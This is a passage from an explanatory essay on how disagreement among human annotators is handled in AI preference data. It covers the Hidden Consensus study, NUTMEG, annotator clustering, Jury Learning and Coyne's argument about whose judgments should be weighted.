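Annotators sometimes have to choose one answer when they would accept several. A person asked when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a single reward target can hide valid answers.

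Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local and often sensitive subjects. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers and could mark any number of them as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support. A rule that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others, and on 44 prompts it would have needed a tie-break to choose one.

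The 79% figure is weaker evidence of different values than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, two or more answers would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted answers. Their written reasons do show that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical views, but Chua and colleagues present these views as examples and do not estimate how common they were.

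The study is more useful for showing a problem with forced choices. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt. A record of only the preferred answer does not show whether the other was unacceptable or almost as good.

### Models with more than one truth

Several methods relax the assumption of a single truth, but they need more information than most preference datasets contain.

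| Method | What it estimates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a spread | Average score and level of disagreement | Several labels per pair |
| NUTMEG | A true label for each group and each annotator's competence | Annotator identifiers, group membership, enough labels from each group |
| Annotator clusters | A score for each item in each cluster | Annotator identifiers and many shared items |
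| Jury learning | Each annotator's likely response to a new item | Annotator identifiers, many labeled texts, and group attributes if seats depend on them |

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group. In this model, an annotator who is trying gives their own group's label. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) places NUTMEG in the same family as Dawid–Skene, since both infer hidden truths and annotators' reliability together. In the joke example, NUTMEG could record the religious jokes as offensive for one group and acceptable for the other, and estimate that all five annotators are highly competent.

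Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data in which a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE became worse at recovering the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. The simulation favors NUTMEG because every member of a group held the same view, as the model assumes.

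Learning a small group's views requires many labels. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views. At 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15, because when only five annotators from a large pool judge each item, 59% of items will have no label from the group. Recruiting more people from the group, or assigning its members to the contested items, is cheaper than collecting more labels for every item.

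On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness judgments better than classifiers trained on majority, MACE or individual labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people's views on offensiveness in that dataset did not differ between the demographic groups they tested.

A developer can also infer groups of annotators from their labels. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people each judge whether 3,000 Italian social-media comments about immigration were racist. One person labeled 379 comments racist and another labeled 1,575. The model sorted the annotators into clusters of six and four, gave every comment a severity score for each cluster, and estimated a separate threshold for each annotator. It could therefore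 distinguish a person who was reluctant to use the label from one who ranked the comments' severity differently.

The two clusters' scores had a correlation of 0.60, with disagreement concentrated on politically charged comments. The annotators had similar social and demographic backgrounds, so a model that relied on demographic groups might have missed this division. But having every annotator label the same items is expensive, and clustering doesn't show why the groups disagree. In the medical example, the same method could separate annotators who used the outdated list from those who didn't, and a developer who treated the two clusters as equally valid perspectives would preserve a dangerous mistake.

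*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the developer choose whose views count. Its model predicts how every annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with a certain mix of ethnic backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description and combines their predicted labels into a verdict.

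In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White people found among the original dataset's annotators. These juries changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. The changed decisions show that the choice of jury matters, but there was no independent answer key for checking whether they were better. A jury still produces a single verdict, so a minority of jurors can lose every time.

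### Whose judgment should count

These methods can describe a disagreement, but a developer who needs one answer still has to decide how much each view should count. Coyne argues that the right weighting depends on which of the roles described earlier the developer has given the annotators. Coyne discusses agreement scores and answer keys rather than Dawid–Skene weights, but the argument also applies to those weights because Dawid–Skene estimates competence largely from agreement.

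| Role of the annotators | Is it legitimate to weight by competence? |
|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Yes, if competence means agreement with the designers |
| Giving evidence of a fact | Yes, if competence means knowledge of the subject |
| Giving evidence of a community's views | No, except to discount careless labels |
| Deciding as representatives of the public | No, because influence comes from standing rather than accuracy |

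In the first role, removing people who disagree with the designers makes sense. The InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. If the developer wanted to learn what the public thinks, the same cutoff would exclude people whose opinions it needs. Presenting the resulting labels as the public's view would also be misleading, and Coyne warns that this can make developers seem less responsible for a model's behavior than they are.

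Severity raises the same issue. If the developer has defined how serious a harm must be before the label applies, a severity adjustment can bring annotators' labels closer to that definition. But if the developer wants to learn how serious the public thinks a harm must be, the adjustment removes some of that information.

Coyne treats the answers to most questions of offensiveness as evidence of a community's views. For the religious jokes, a developer would estimate the share of people who object. Two of the five annotators objected, but if religious people like them make up 10% of the chatbot's users, the estimate is 10%. This method weights annotators by the makeup of the population rather than by their agreement with each other. The developer must still decide whether an objection from 10% of users is enough for the chatbot to refuse.

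Someone who believes that mocking the sacred is objectively wrong could reject this classification and say that the two religious annotators were right and the other three were mistaken. Coyne allows that annotators may give evidence of moral facts, and cites the view that people in a particular position may notice harms that outsiders miss. On that view, members of an affected group could deserve more weight because they know more, and agreement with the other annotators would be a poor measure of that knowledge.

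An alternative is to give each annotator one vote, but Gordon and colleagues argue that a majority vote also determines whose views count, though implicitly. With equal votes, the secular group has three of the five votes on the jokes and controls every contested label. Recruiting one more secular annotator instead of a religious one can decide the labels of all 200 jokes. Coyne similarly argues that combining separate values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into a single reward already gives each one a weight.

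This reply shows that equal votes need a justification, but not that every way of weighting votes is equally justified. The case for equal votes is strong when annotators are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decision. Most annotator pools are not chosen this way, and Coyne thinks that being hired does not by itself give annotators authority. Even a representative vote is harder to defend if the same people always lose. A common defense of majority rule is that people who lose one vote may win the next, but the two religious annotators lost all 200 votes on jokes about religion.

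Coyne recommends that developers ask about each quality separately and use a different procedure for each. Suppose a chatbot answers the ibuprofen question with a joke about prayer. Pharmacists could judge whether the medical advice is correct, and the developer could give more weight to those who do well on gold questions. A representative sample of users could judge whether the joke is offensive, with no penalty for disagreeing with the majority. If annotators give only one overall preference, the developer can't tell a pharmacist's warning about the drug from an objection to the joke.
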